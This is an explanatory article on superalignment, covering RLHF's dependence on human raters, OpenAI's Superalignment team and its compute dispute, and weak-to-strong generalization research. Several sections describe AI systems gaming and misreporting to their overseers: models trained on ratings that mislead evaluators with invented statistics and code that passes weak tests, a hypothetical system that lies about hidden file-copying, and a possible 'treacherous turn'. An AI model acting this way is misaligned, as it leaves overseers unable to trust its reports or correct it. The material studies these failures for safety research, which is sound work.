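# Superalignment: aligning AI systems smarter than their human overseers, and its place in the US regulatory debate

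## What superalignment means and why human judgement is the weak point

Superalignment is the problem of making AI systems that are much smarter than people do what people intend. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, brought the word into use in July 2023, when it announced a research team of that name. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI asked: "How do we ensure AI systems much smarter than humans follow human intent?" The company saw supervision as the difficulty. Developers train today's chatbots largely by having people judge their output, and this method stops working once a system's work is too good or too strange for people to judge. The problem has since become part of a US debate over whether the law should test, restrict or leave alone the companies that build such systems.

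*AISN 14*, an issue of an AI safety newsletter, explained superalignment as making superintelligent systems act according to human intent, rather than doing alignment exceptionally well. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans across nearly all intellectual work. It is a higher level of capability than artificial general intelligence (AGI), though definitions of the boundary vary. *Research on Superalignment Should Advance Now* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2025) uses U for the quality of a solution. It defines a system as AGI if its solutions score at least as well as a human's on every task, U(AI) ≥ U(human), and as superintelligent if they score far higher on every task, U(AI) ≫ U(human). OpenAI said it deliberately chose superintelligence over AGI as the more difficult target.

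Superalignment is a different problem from misuse. A chatbot that helps a user commit fraud has followed the user's intent, and the harm comes from that intent. An OpenAI research page on superalignment refers to systems that follow "their operator's intent", and a system that did so perfectly would serve a malicious operator as faithfully as a decent one. Superalignment also differs from aligning today's models, because an expert with enough time can usually still tell whether a current model's answer is good. In its announcement, OpenAI treated misuse and the safety of current models as existing work that the new team would add to.

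Academic definitions are broader. *The Road to Artificial SuperIntelligence*, a survey by Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2024), uses the term to cover "supervising, controlling, and governing" a superintelligence. It traces the idea to scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems when direct human supervision falls short. Kim, Yi and colleagues call superalignment the extreme case of scalable oversight, where even the most capable human cannot supply the training signal. This might be because nobody can solve the task or check a proposed solution, or because nobody can foresee which tasks will come up. Oddly, their formal definition combines competence and good conduct in a single score, U, so a system counts as aligned once it scores at least as well as a person. OpenAI's narrower question is more useful for most purposes, because a system could excel at every task and still ignore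 what its operators wanted.

### How RLHF leans on the rater

The method at issue is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a 2023 OpenAI paper by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, describes how developers reinforce behaviour that human evaluators rate highly and penalise behaviour they rate poorly.

In practice, the process starts with a model that can already write passable answers, usually because developers have trained it to imitate good examples. Human judgement therefore enters before any rating begins, because somebody had to decide which examples were good. The model then produces outputs for a large set of prompts, which takes no human judgement. Next, human raters score each output or pick the better of two, which works only if they can tell good outputs from bad ones.

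Human raters are slow and expensive, so developers use their ratings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict the score a rater would give. The reward model learns to reproduce the raters' judgements, including their mistakes. The original model then generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the original model to make high-scoring answers more likely. No person takes part in this last stage, but it still depends on the raters because the reward model's only information about quality comes from their ratings. After training, developers commonly use human ratings again to check whether the model has improved.

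*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) distinguishes three rewards that RLHF tends to blur together. The oracle reward measures what developers actually want, such as a program that works. Determining it requires experts with no time limit, which is too expensive at scale. The human reward is the rating a person gives under time pressure, and the proxy reward is the reward model's estimate of that rating. Training increases the proxy reward, but whether the oracle reward also rises depends on how well the raters judged.

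The standard example of human judgement failing is software too complicated for people to evaluate reliably. OpenAI's research page describes a hypothetical future system that proposes a million lines of extremely complicated code in a programming language that it invented. Burns and colleagues use the same example without the invented language. They write that a human supervisor could not reliably tell whether the code follows the user's intentions, whether the system answers questions about the code honestly, or whether the code is safe to run.

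The rater cannot read the language the code is written in, and even if she could, reading a line a second without sleep would take her more than eleven days. She has her original request, the system's own account of what the code does, and perhaps the results of some tests, which cover the cases she thought of. She would learn more by running the whole program, but part of her job is to judge whether it is safe to run. So she rates what she can see, and gives a high mark because the account is clear and the tests pass.

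The reward model learns from that mark to favour clear accounts and passing tests. The system loses no reward for a fault in a case she never tried, or for a routine that copies her files to somewhere they should not go. If she asks whether the code does anything like that, a false "no" gets the same reward as a true one, and a higher reward than an honest "yes" that would have worried her.

The example is hypothetical. It is deliberately strange in order to rule out the remedies that work today, such as a second opinion or a specialist who knows the language.

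1. On hard enough work, raters pass errors without noticing them.
2. Training on their ratings then rewards whatever looks right to a rater, and some of that is wrong.
3. A capable system may learn to exploit the difference, and get better at looking right without getting better at being right.
4. As systems pull further ahead of people, the difference grows, and people lose the means of finding out that it has grown.

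The evidence for these claims varies in strength. It is well documented that people miss errors. RLHF by design trains models to earn high ratings, even when the ratings are wrong, and experimenters have seen misleading language increase along with good ratings. There is evidence that models learn to exploit their raters, but other researchers have challenged the best-known experiment. The last claim is extrapolation, because nobody has tested it on a superintelligence, which Kim, Ryu and colleagues still described as hypothetical when they revised their survey in June 2026.

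### What people miss

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawyer filed a brief that cited cases a chatbot had invented. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) collects later examples. In one, a lawyer cited non-existent cases without noticing, and the trial court relied on them in an order that the appellate court later vacated. Reviewers at leading conferences have also missed fabricated references in papers. Even a low error rate can be a problem, because a reader who checks outputs one by one can miss rare errors, which then add up. AI-written clinical summaries, for example, contained fabrications in 1.47% of cases and omissions in 3.45%.

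In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) report three studies of people supervising an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks, in this case through a web browser. Each study had twelve participants. In the first, the researchers asked how much a particular family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and ten of twelve attempts ended in a wrong answer. One participant, ordering a pizza with sides, read in the agent's log that it had put three items in the cart and believed it, although the cart held only two.

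The researchers then redesigned the display. In the last study, participants found errors faster with the new version, by about two thirds of a standard deviation, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent had been right. The study had only twelve participants, and they were users checking errands rather than RLHF raters producing training data. Still, the rise in misplaced confidence suggests that a clearer presentation may not solve the problem by itself.

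Human judgement may get worse as people oversee more automated systems. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this work erodes the skills that oversight needs. People who approve one request after another stop reading them, and people who no longer do a task themselves become less able to tell when it has gone wrong. Their poor approvals may then enter training as feedback. The position paper draws on other people's research, much of it on earlier kinds of automation, so it makes the decline plausible but doesn't measure it in raters.

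The amount of material to review is another obstacle. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) looked for chatbot failures that users had not noticed, and found that a thorough human review of even one conversation was often feasible only with AI assistance. Recent models did most of the work, and the paper acknowledges that this may have gone well partly because they were much more capable than the models in the conversations. Superalignment lacks that advantage, because the overseer is less capable than the system being judged.

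Nearly all of these failures happened because people didn't make the effort to check. Someone could have looked up the invented cases, and the aquarium sum is simple arithmetic once the prices are right. Superalignment is concerned with errors that people couldn't find however carefully they checked. Everyday failures are only an indirect warning about those errors, because they show that people already approve work easily even when a careful person could check it.

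### Does training teach models to exploit it?

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF. After RLHF, more than 80% of its responses got the evaluator's top rating, a 48% increase. In a marketplace test, all four kinds of misleading language that the researchers tracked became more frequent: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims, and paltering, which is misleading someone with literally true statements. The increases were smaller on a test of political neutrality, between about 4% and 10%. Ratings and misleading language increased together, as the argument predicts, but these results do not settle whether people came to believe more false things.

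Wen and colleagues set out to measure this using two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a model read a long passage (about 5,000 tokens on average, where a token is a word or part of a word), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a problem. The models were small, with about seven billion parameters each.

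For the reading task, the researchers trained one reward model on human judgements of this kind of argument and another on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two chatbots' answers. They didn't have enough human ratings for programming, so they first watched how their raters worked. Because the raters wrote two or three simple tests per program, the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the dataset.

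The human evaluation then took about 150 hours. Thirty-five people hired online, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge each answer to a reading question, with the passage in front of them. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

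| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs approved, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. The evaluators approved more because the outputs had become more convincing, and in the task-specific reading setting they were wrong more than half the time. They spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so laziness does not explain the extra approvals.

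After RLHF, the models misled evaluators in several ways. They invented statistics that evaluators found authoritative, and they stopped making the obvious mistake of arguing for one answer and then the other. Their wrong programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on tests, which the programs then passed. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The model before RLHF also got the same problem wrong, and its program passed 58.3% of the full set, but its structure made the faulty part easy to find. When the researchers trained on the oracle reward instead, the models misled people far less, which suggests that the effect came from flawed ratings rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

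For a while this was the obvious study to cite, but it now needs a caveat. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026) and found that the reading passages were cut so short in training that, as estimated by the AI model GPT-4o, the remaining text lacked the answer in 86 to 88% of cases. The reward models never saw the passage. A model trained this way learns to give convincing answers because it cannot learn which ones are correct. About a third of the programming prompts were also cut off.

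They reran the reading task with the general reward model, using a newer model and full passages, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. When they shortened the passages again and kept the newer model, accuracy hovered around chance without falling as the reward rose. So the shortened passages cannot be the whole explanation either; the choice of model, or some smaller change to the setup, also mattered. They did not rerun the other two settings or repeat the human evaluation.

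Wen and colleagues replied in the forum version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They wrote that cutting inputs is common in RL software, and that withholding the passage imitated real raters, who do not have time to check a long article. They stood by the claim that the misleading behaviour was unintended.

The reply suits superalignment better than ordinary RLHF, because superalignment is about judges who have no way of checking the answers. But in the reading task the model usually lacked the passage too, so it had no truth to conceal. The system that people fear would know the right answer and give a wrong one because it scores as well. The programming result is stronger, since most of those prompts were complete, and the critics would be "somewhat surprised" if the faults explained most of the effect there. They also accept that optimising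 for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and write that it has already done so in commercial products trained on users' reactions. It is still unclear how often that incentive leads to misleading answers when paid raters do the judging and both they and the model have the information they need.

### Two responses and a dissent

Scalable oversight aims to strengthen the human rater. One model may criticise another's work or break a problem into pieces small enough for a person to check, or two models may debate in front of a human judge. Burns and colleagues point out that such methods usually require a problem that can be split into pieces, or one where checking an answer is easier than producing it. A million lines of tangled code may not meet either condition.

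The other response accepts that supervision will stay flawed and tries to get models to generalise beyond it. People would supervise the tasks they can judge, and developers would look for ways to make the resulting good behaviour carry over to tasks people cannot judge. Burns and colleagues study this by having a weak model train a stronger one. They hope the supervisor will only need to draw out what the strong model already knows, which may include whether its code does what the user asked. But the strong model might instead learn to copy its supervisor's mistakes. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) notes that it is difficult to verify that a model has generalised correctly when people do not know the correct answer themselves.

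Alignment could fail even if human raters never made mistakes, so their judgement may not be the main difficulty. Training acts only on behaviour in the situations it includes, and quite different goals can produce the same behaviour there. A perfect judge would give identical ratings to a system that wants to help its operators and one that wants high ratings. The two would behave differently later, when the ratings stopped or when the system grew powerful enough to do without approval. Kim, Yi and colleagues warn of such a moment, which they call a "treacherous turn". In a footnote to its 2023 announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that assumptions besides the one about human supervision could fail. It gave the examples that models might not generalise well once in use, or might learn to detect and undermine supervision during training.

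On this view, better raters are worth having but will not be enough, because a developer also needs a way to examine what produces a model's behaviour. Wen and colleagues tried this on a small scale with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. A probe of this type had scored 99.3% (guessing gets 50%) at spotting bad code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to sabotage its work. On Wen and colleagues' model, which nobody had trained to mislead anyone, the probe did little better than guessing.

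## OpenAI's Superalignment team, 2023 to 2024

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. OpenAI pledged the effort 20% of the computing power, or compute, that it had secured by that date. The company said it was in a hurry because it believed superintelligence could arrive "this decade", though it seemed far off. In a footnote to the announcement, it said the solution would have to convince other researchers in machine learning and safety.

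Later that month, Leike explained the plan in detail in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, an episode of Daniel Filan's AI safety podcast AXRP. He put the deadline at mid-2027 and said the team had chosen four years because the goal should feel achievable and the results should still be useful if AI progressed very fast. The team had about 20 people at the time of the interview. Other teams worked on aligning ChatGPT, a project that had grown to probably more than a hundred staff.

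### Why build a researcher first

The team planned to align a superintelligence indirectly, by building a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, an AI system that proposes, runs and analyses alignment experiments. OpenAI would then run a great many copies of it. The copies would first work out how to align a somewhat more capable version of themselves. That version would do the same for its successor, and so on, until one of these systems could work out how to align a superintelligence.

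Leike divided the research into two kinds of task. One was ordinary machine learning engineering, such as coding an experiment, running it and reading the results. He expected the industry to automate that anyway. The other was deciding which experiments were worth running, or what to try next after finishing a paper. He saw automating this second kind as his team's particular job. He hoped to hand over 99% or even 99.9% of the tasks. The last few per cent matter because the remaining human work limits total output. If people still have to do one task in every hundred, the same staff can produce at most about a hundred times as much research.

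Compute was central to the plan because good alignment researchers are scarce, but a company with one working automated researcher can buy more chips to run more copies. Leike said the aim was to "turn compute into alignment".

Leike gave several reasons why a human-level system should be easier to align than a superintelligence. People can usually judge research more easily than they can produce it, as peer reviewers do, and they might be able to follow a human-level system's research. Unlike a superintelligence, which would have to be trustworthy at everything, the system would need to be trustworthy only at alignment research. It also would not have to compete with other companies' products. Leike thought his team could accept a high "alignment tax", the performance a developer gives up for safety, because the only alternative was hiring more people.

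The plan did not specify how to align superintelligence itself. Leike expected the eventual solution to look quite different from current methods, perhaps with mathematical guarantees, and said he didn't know what it would be. His schedule allowed two years to find the right techniques and a third to finish most of the automated researcher, which left about a year for aligning superintelligence. He acknowledged that the schedule depended on other people's progress. The team had already tried using GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for alignment research and found that it wasn't smart enough to be very useful.

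Leike put the chance that some version of the plan would eventually work at 85%, up from about 60% a year earlier. Filan mentioned a play-money prediction market that gave the team a 15% chance of success within four years, whereas Leike's figure had no deadline.

### Training it, checking it and trying to fool the checks

The plan for aligning the automated researcher had three parts. The first was scalable oversight, beginning with a model that criticises another model's output, because a rater who would never have found a bug in a long program can often confirm one that somebody points out. Leike wanted to repeat the process, using each pair of person and assistant to train a system for harder work. The team would also study how models generalise from easy problems to hard ones, which became the subject of its first paper.

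The second part was validation, meaning tests that play no role in training. Leike wanted these tests to separate a system that tries to help from one that only pretends to. If developers trained a model to pass a test, it would no longer be independent evidence, because a pretender would learn to pass it too. OpenAI planned to automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in a model's internal workings. Leike also proposed training two automated researchers by different methods and having each check the other's answers.

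He thought it would be crazy not to try reading models' internals, since researchers can measure every artificial neuron exactly, but they had not yet learned much that was useful about large language models. He thought alignment might succeed without this work, and he had no good explanation of how the work alone could solve the problem.

For the third part, the team would deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them. It might give a model a secret goal, such as persuading someone to say a certain catchphrase or running a computer command that does nothing. Such goals require deception but do no damage if achieved. The researchers would then measure how much help the model needed before it could lie consistently enough to pass their checks. If it needed a lot, that would be some evidence that a model that became deceptive by accident was unlikely to pass.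 They would not train a model to copy itself out of the company's computers, because the model might become good at it.

### Trusting the first one

Filan asked Leike about an objection that critics had made to the whole approach. A useful AI alignment researcher would have to be clever, creative, able to plan, and expert in how AI systems go wrong. A system with those abilities would already be dangerous if it were misaligned, so OpenAI would have to align it before relying on its help. If people could do that unaided, it is unclear which problems would be left for it to solve.

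Leike agreed that trust was the critical question. A dishonest system could recommend techniques that gave it more power once people adopted them. But he thought the danger depended on which abilities models gained first, and that researchers could measure this. They could test how well a model lies, or how well it could break security and copy itself elsewhere, and compare the results with how useful it is for research. There might be a period when a model is good enough at research to be useful but still too poor at deception to be a serious threat.

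He also argued that the system would not need long-term goals. People could give it small, separate jobs, such as suggesting the next experiment after a paper, and combine the results. They could reward each step instead of waiting years to see whether the project succeeded.

Filan was not fully persuaded, and he had a point. Choosing the next experiment well requires some idea of the whole programme's purpose, and a system that does 99.9% of the work will make many such choices. Leike replied that people could supply the broader goal in their instructions and reward suggested directions that looked better than any they could have thought of themselves. But the human rater would then be judging work she may be unable to evaluate reliably, which is the problem the team was meant to solve. Leike himself said that experts disagree about which alignment research is promising, so she would have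 no settled answers to judge it against.

Filan saw the same risk in the critiques. A model might learn to write criticism that sounds right to people, and people who rely on it would then get better at rewarding things that sound right. Leike called this a valid concern and proposed an experiment to measure it. Researchers would plant flaws in good answers and train a copy of the model to distinguish the flawed versions from the originals. They would then ask the model for critiques and count how often it mentioned the flaws. If the copy detected many flaws that the critiques left out, the model would be failing to report problems it had the information to find.

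This test works even where no expert knows the full answer, provided that the planted flaws make the work worse. It is the best part of Leike's reply. He proposed ways to find out whether anyone could trust the first automated researcher before handing the work over to it, but he hadn't shown that anyone could, and he didn't claim to have. Finding out would take time, staff and a great deal of compute.

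### The end of the team and the missing compute

Sutskever and Leike both left OpenAI in May 2024, within days of each other. On 17 May, Leike wrote on X that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities, and that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI then disbanded the team, with more than three of its four years left, and moved the remaining members, about 25 people, to other work.

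Four days later, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that OpenAI had never given the team anything close to the promised amount, citing half a dozen unnamed people familiar with the team. They said the team got a much smaller share through the company's ordinary quarterly budget, and that senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. Leike had said publicly that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute".

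Five of the sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, then a board member, voted to fire chief executive Sam Altman. Staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever never came back to work. The sources thought the team had lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments over chips. One source disagreed and said the shortage had been there from the start.

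The sources were anonymous, and some may have had grievances. They also had reasons to keep quiet, since they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. Leike's complaint supports their claim of a shortage, though not the exact amount. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends partly on what it had promised, and the wording left three things open:

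- **How much.** Leike told Filan that compute "secured to date" meant everything the company could already use plus everything it had ordered. That fixed the amount in July 2023. If OpenAI's total compute later grew tenfold, the pledge would come to 2% of the new total.
- **When.** One of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the team how to spread the 20% over the four years. It could have meant 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth.
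- **For whom.** OpenAI had promised the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". It described the new team as its main research bet but expected many other teams to contribute.

So OpenAI could say in May 2024 that it still had three years to deliver, but that is a weak defence of turning down the team's requests. Leike had explained the pledge as an assurance that compute would be available when the research needed it. According to the sources, the team was refused compute it asked for while it was still well below 20%.

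Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike on X, thanking him and saying that safety work had to keep up with each new model through rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop. Kahn took this as a shift away from theories about future models and towards testing models in development. The contrast is a little unfair to the team, since most of what Leike had proposed was also experimental. But the team's experiments were meant to prepare for the time when people can't recognise a bad result and testing each new model no longer works.

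### The senators' letter

On 22 July 2024 five senators wrote to Altman: the Democrats Brian Schatz, Ben Ray Luján, Peter Welch and Mark Warner, and the independent Angus King. They asked twelve questions and requested answers by 13 August. Their letter (US Senate, 2024) cites both OpenAI's announcement and the Fortune investigation. They first asked whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research. If so, they asked what steps it was taking, and if not, what the real percentage was.

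They also asked whether OpenAI would stop enforcing agreements that barred former employees from criticising it, how staff could raise safety concerns, and how the company protected its models from theft. They asked whether independent experts could test OpenAI's systems before release, and whether the company would give US government agencies its next major model to test before deployment.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024), he said the company would continue to uphold the 20% promise over multiple years and would not enforce the non-disparagement agreements unless both sides had agreed not to criticise each other. Altman added on X that OpenAI was working with the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, on early access to its next model.

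Kwon wrote that OpenAI had always intended the compute commitment for safety work across the company, not for one team. Altman made the same point in a post that NDTV carried. The original promise was indeed not to the Superalignment team alone, but Kwon and Altman had also widened its purpose from superintelligence alignment to AI safety in general, including the work on current models that OpenAI had kept separate in 2023. Under this wider reading, compute used to make ChatGPT safer could count towards the 20%, and the company could keep its promise without doing any more superalignment research. Kwon did not say how much compute OpenAI had used towards the commitment so far.

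The senators had little power to press him. Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law and the White House was relying largely on voluntary commitments, according to ITPro Today's *Senate Democrats Demand OpenAI Detail Efforts To Make Its AI Safe*. The pledge was also voluntary, and OpenAI had written it, interpreted it and reported on its own compliance. That September, William Saunders, a former member of the team, testified before a Senate subcommittee.

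### Where the work went

Leike joined Anthropic, a rival AI company, in May 2024 and continued to work on alignment there. Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence the following month. According to a Verge report that TechYes reposted, John Schulman, another OpenAI co-founder, was to take over Leike's duties. Schulman also left for Anthropic that August.

By late 2026 several people at OpenAI shared responsibility for the problem. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) cited a Wired report that the company had put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, its new vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. Jakub Pachocki, who holds Sutskever's old post of chief scientist, called for stronger safeguards and international coordination in *An Alien Mind* (2026). Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la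 empresa* (2026) reported that Aleksander Madry returned in October, after several months away, to work with Pachocki on the risks of increasingly capable AI. Madry had previously led Preparedness, the OpenAI team that tests models for catastrophic risks.

In another dispute between OpenAI and its safety staff, three researchers it had fired said in The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* that they had warned internally about new model designs that could be harder to understand or control. OpenAI said it had fired them for breaking rules on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. They disputed this and said the company had never told them in writing what information they had allegedly mishandled.

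Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop RLHF, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, with a seat on the committee that oversees safety. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He noted that OpenAI had predicted it might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. Leike's team had planned to have ways to check such a system before anyone handed research over to it. Christiano asked outsiders to judge OpenAI and its competitors by behaviour and results they could verify, unlike the 20% pledge, which outsiders had never been able to verify.

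## Training a strong model on a weak model's answers

In the Superalignment team's first paper, published in December 2023, Burns and colleagues asked whether a supervisor can train a system more capable than itself without limiting it to the supervisor's level. Nobody could test that with people and a superintelligence, so they used two language models. A small one stood in for the human, and a much larger one stood in for the system the human could no longer judge. They used the term "weak-to-strong generalization" for cases where the larger model learned from the smaller one's flawed answers and still outperformed it.

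### Three models and one score

The researchers began with a small pretrained model, which had learned to predict text but had not been trained for any particular task. To make the weak supervisor, they finetuned this model (trained it a little further) on correct answers to one part of a dataset. The weak supervisor then answered the questions in another part, making some mistakes, and its answers became the labels for the next step.

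Next, they finetuned a large pretrained model, the strong student, on those labels, which were correct only where the supervisor happened to be right. Finally, they finetuned a fresh copy of the large model on correct answers to measure how well it could do with perfect supervision. They treated this ceiling model's score as a measure of the large model's full capability on the task.

All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as pretraining the smallest. The supervisors that the paper calls "GPT-2-level", after an OpenAI model from 2019, were small models from this family, not GPT-2 itself.

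The researchers used three sets of tasks:

- **Language.** They took 22 public datasets on ethics, common sense, logical inference, sentiment and other subjects, and turned them all into yes-or-no questions. Guessing scored 50%.
- **Chess.** The models had to find the best next move in puzzles from the website Lichess.
- **ChatGPT reward modelling.** The models had to predict which of several replies a human rater had preferred, using OpenAI's private data. This is the reward-model stage of RLHF, which makes it the closest of the three to the problem the team was set up to solve.

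To compare results across tasks, the paper uses a score called performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of the answers right, the student 84% and the ceiling model 90%. The student has closed 24 of the 30 points between its supervisor and the ceiling model, so its PGR is 24/30, or 0.8. A PGR of 0 means that the student did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means that it matched the ceiling model despite the supervisor's wrong answers. PGR does not measure the student's error rate, which is still 16% in this example.

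### What the students recovered

Students outperformed their supervisors in almost every setting, but the size of the improvement varied a great deal.

| Tasks | PGR with plain finetuning | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Over 0.2 even with very weak supervisors; often over 0.5 for the largest students | A "confidence loss", which raised the median from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 for the smallest supervisor and largest student |
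| Chess | Close to 0 with the smallest supervisors; over 0.4 where supervisor and student were close in size | Training through models of intermediate size |
| Reward modelling | About 0.1, and almost never over 0.2 | Extra training on the text of the conversations, which added about 0.1 to 0.2 |

According to the paper's summary, when a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, plain finetuning typically recovered about half the performance gap, and the confidence loss raised this to nearly 80%. For the models furthest apart in size, the median recovery with plain finetuning was lower, at about 25%, so the confidence loss made more difference there than the summary's figures imply.

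The chess results are less encouraging for superalignment. For any given supervisor, PGR fell as the student got larger, and superalignment involves very large gaps between supervisor and student. In some cases, finetuning on a much weaker supervisor's labels made the student play worse than it did with no finetuning.

The researchers also used chess to test bootstrapping, the idea behind OpenAI's plan to have each generation of AI align the next. The smallest model labelled puzzles to train a slightly larger one, which did the same for a third, larger model, which then labelled puzzles for the final student. This improved results on chess, especially for the largest students. In early experiments it helped only a little on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling.

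Reward modelling, the task most relevant to RLHF, produced the worst results. Burns and colleagues improved them by training the student on the conversations without showing it which replies people had preferred. When they also used correct answers to choose the best point to stop training, PGR reached about 0.3 to 0.4, but a real overseer wouldn't have those answers. They concluded that plain RLHF will probably work poorly on superhuman models.

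### Rewarding confident disagreement

Plain finetuning penalises the student for departing from a label, even when the label is wrong. When the student was much stronger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell before it had gone through the data once, because it had begun to learn the supervisor's mistakes.

The confidence loss gives the student some protection against this. A loss is the quantity that training tries to reduce, and this one has two parts:

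L = (1 − α) × CE(f, w) + α × CE(f, r)

Here f is the student's probability of "yes", w is the supervisor's, and r is the student's own answer rounded to 1 for yes or 0 for no. CE is cross-entropy, a standard penalty for predictions that differ from a target. The weight α sets how much the student's own answer counts. It starts at 0 and rises over the first fifth of training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others, so the supervisor has the most influence at the start.

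The formula is equivalent to training the student on a blend of the two answers, (1 − α)w + αr. Suppose the right answer to a question is yes. The supervisor gives yes a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8. Plain finetuning would pull the student towards 0.3, so it would end up answering no. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student keeps its correct answer.

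The same calculation can also reinforce a student's mistake. If the correct answer is yes, and the supervisor gives it a probability of 0.9 but the student gives it only 0.4, the student's answer rounds to 0. The target becomes 0.225, so training pushes the student further from the correct answer. The method therefore helps only if the student is usually right when the two disagree. That is more likely when the student is much more capable than its supervisor. The results are consistent with this, since the confidence loss helped most across large gaps and did slightly worse than plain finetuning for smaller students.

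The method also worked for the reason the researchers had hoped. Students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, and in a few settings they matched the correct answers more often than their training labels. But the method relies on knowing roughly how many answers should be yes. The researchers set the rounding threshold so that half of each batch was rounded to yes, which suits balanced yes-or-no questions but not outputs such as a million lines of code.

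### Why wrong labels can draw out right answers

A student model can learn to answer well from a supervisor that answers badly, and Burns and colleagues explain this by what the student learned before finetuning. A large model trained on a great deal of text already represents many of the distinctions the task needs, such as whether a film review is favourable. The labels only have to indicate which distinction the researchers want it to report, and labels that are mostly right may be enough for that.

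Some of their other experiments support this. They trained linear probes to read the correct answer from the large model's internal activity, and these averaged 72% on a selection of the language tasks. After they finetuned the model on weak labels, probes trained the same way averaged 78%, while finetuning the whole model on correct answers reached 82%. Training on partly wrong labels had made the right answers easier to find inside the model. The largest models could also do many of the language tasks almost as well after seeing five examples in a prompt, which suggests that they already had most of the ability.

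But the student could learn to report either the right answer or the answer the supervisor would give. The second fits the labels better because it also matches the supervisor's mistakes. In 2022 Paul Christiano and colleagues gave the name "eliciting latent knowledge" to the general problem of getting a superhuman model to reveal what it knows, even under worst-case assumptions about how it works. They were concerned that training on human judgements could produce a "human simulator", a model that says what a person would say instead of giving its own best answer. Honesty is a special case of the problem, in which the model has to report what it believes.

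Weak-to-strong experiments let researchers study the problem on ordinary models, whose answers they can check, but they do not address the worst case. In the language experiments, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones, though they had more capacity to copy them. So the students usually moved towards the right answer, and theorists have since tried to work out when students do this reliably.

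### When theory guarantees an improvement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a simple relation for tasks where the answer is a number:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

Error here means the average squared difference between a model's answers and the truth. Misfit is the average squared difference between the student's answers and the supervisor's labels after training. The student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the misfit, so if the supervisor's error is 0.10 and the misfit is 0.04, the student's error is at most 0.06.

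The proof represents each possible set of answers to the questions as a point, with the average squared difference between two sets as the squared distance between their points. The student can reach only some of these points, and training takes it to the reachable point nearest the supervisor's. If the reachable points include the correct answers and form a convex set (one that contains the whole straight line between any two of its points), the lines from the student's point to the supervisor's and to the correct answers meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. The result then follows from a version of Pythagoras's theorem.

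The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The task uses squared error.
- The student's reachable answers form a convex set. This holds if developers train only the model's last linear layer, but not in general if they finetune the whole network.
- The student can represent the truth exactly.
- Training finds the best possible fit to the supervisor's labels over all the data, not just over a sample.

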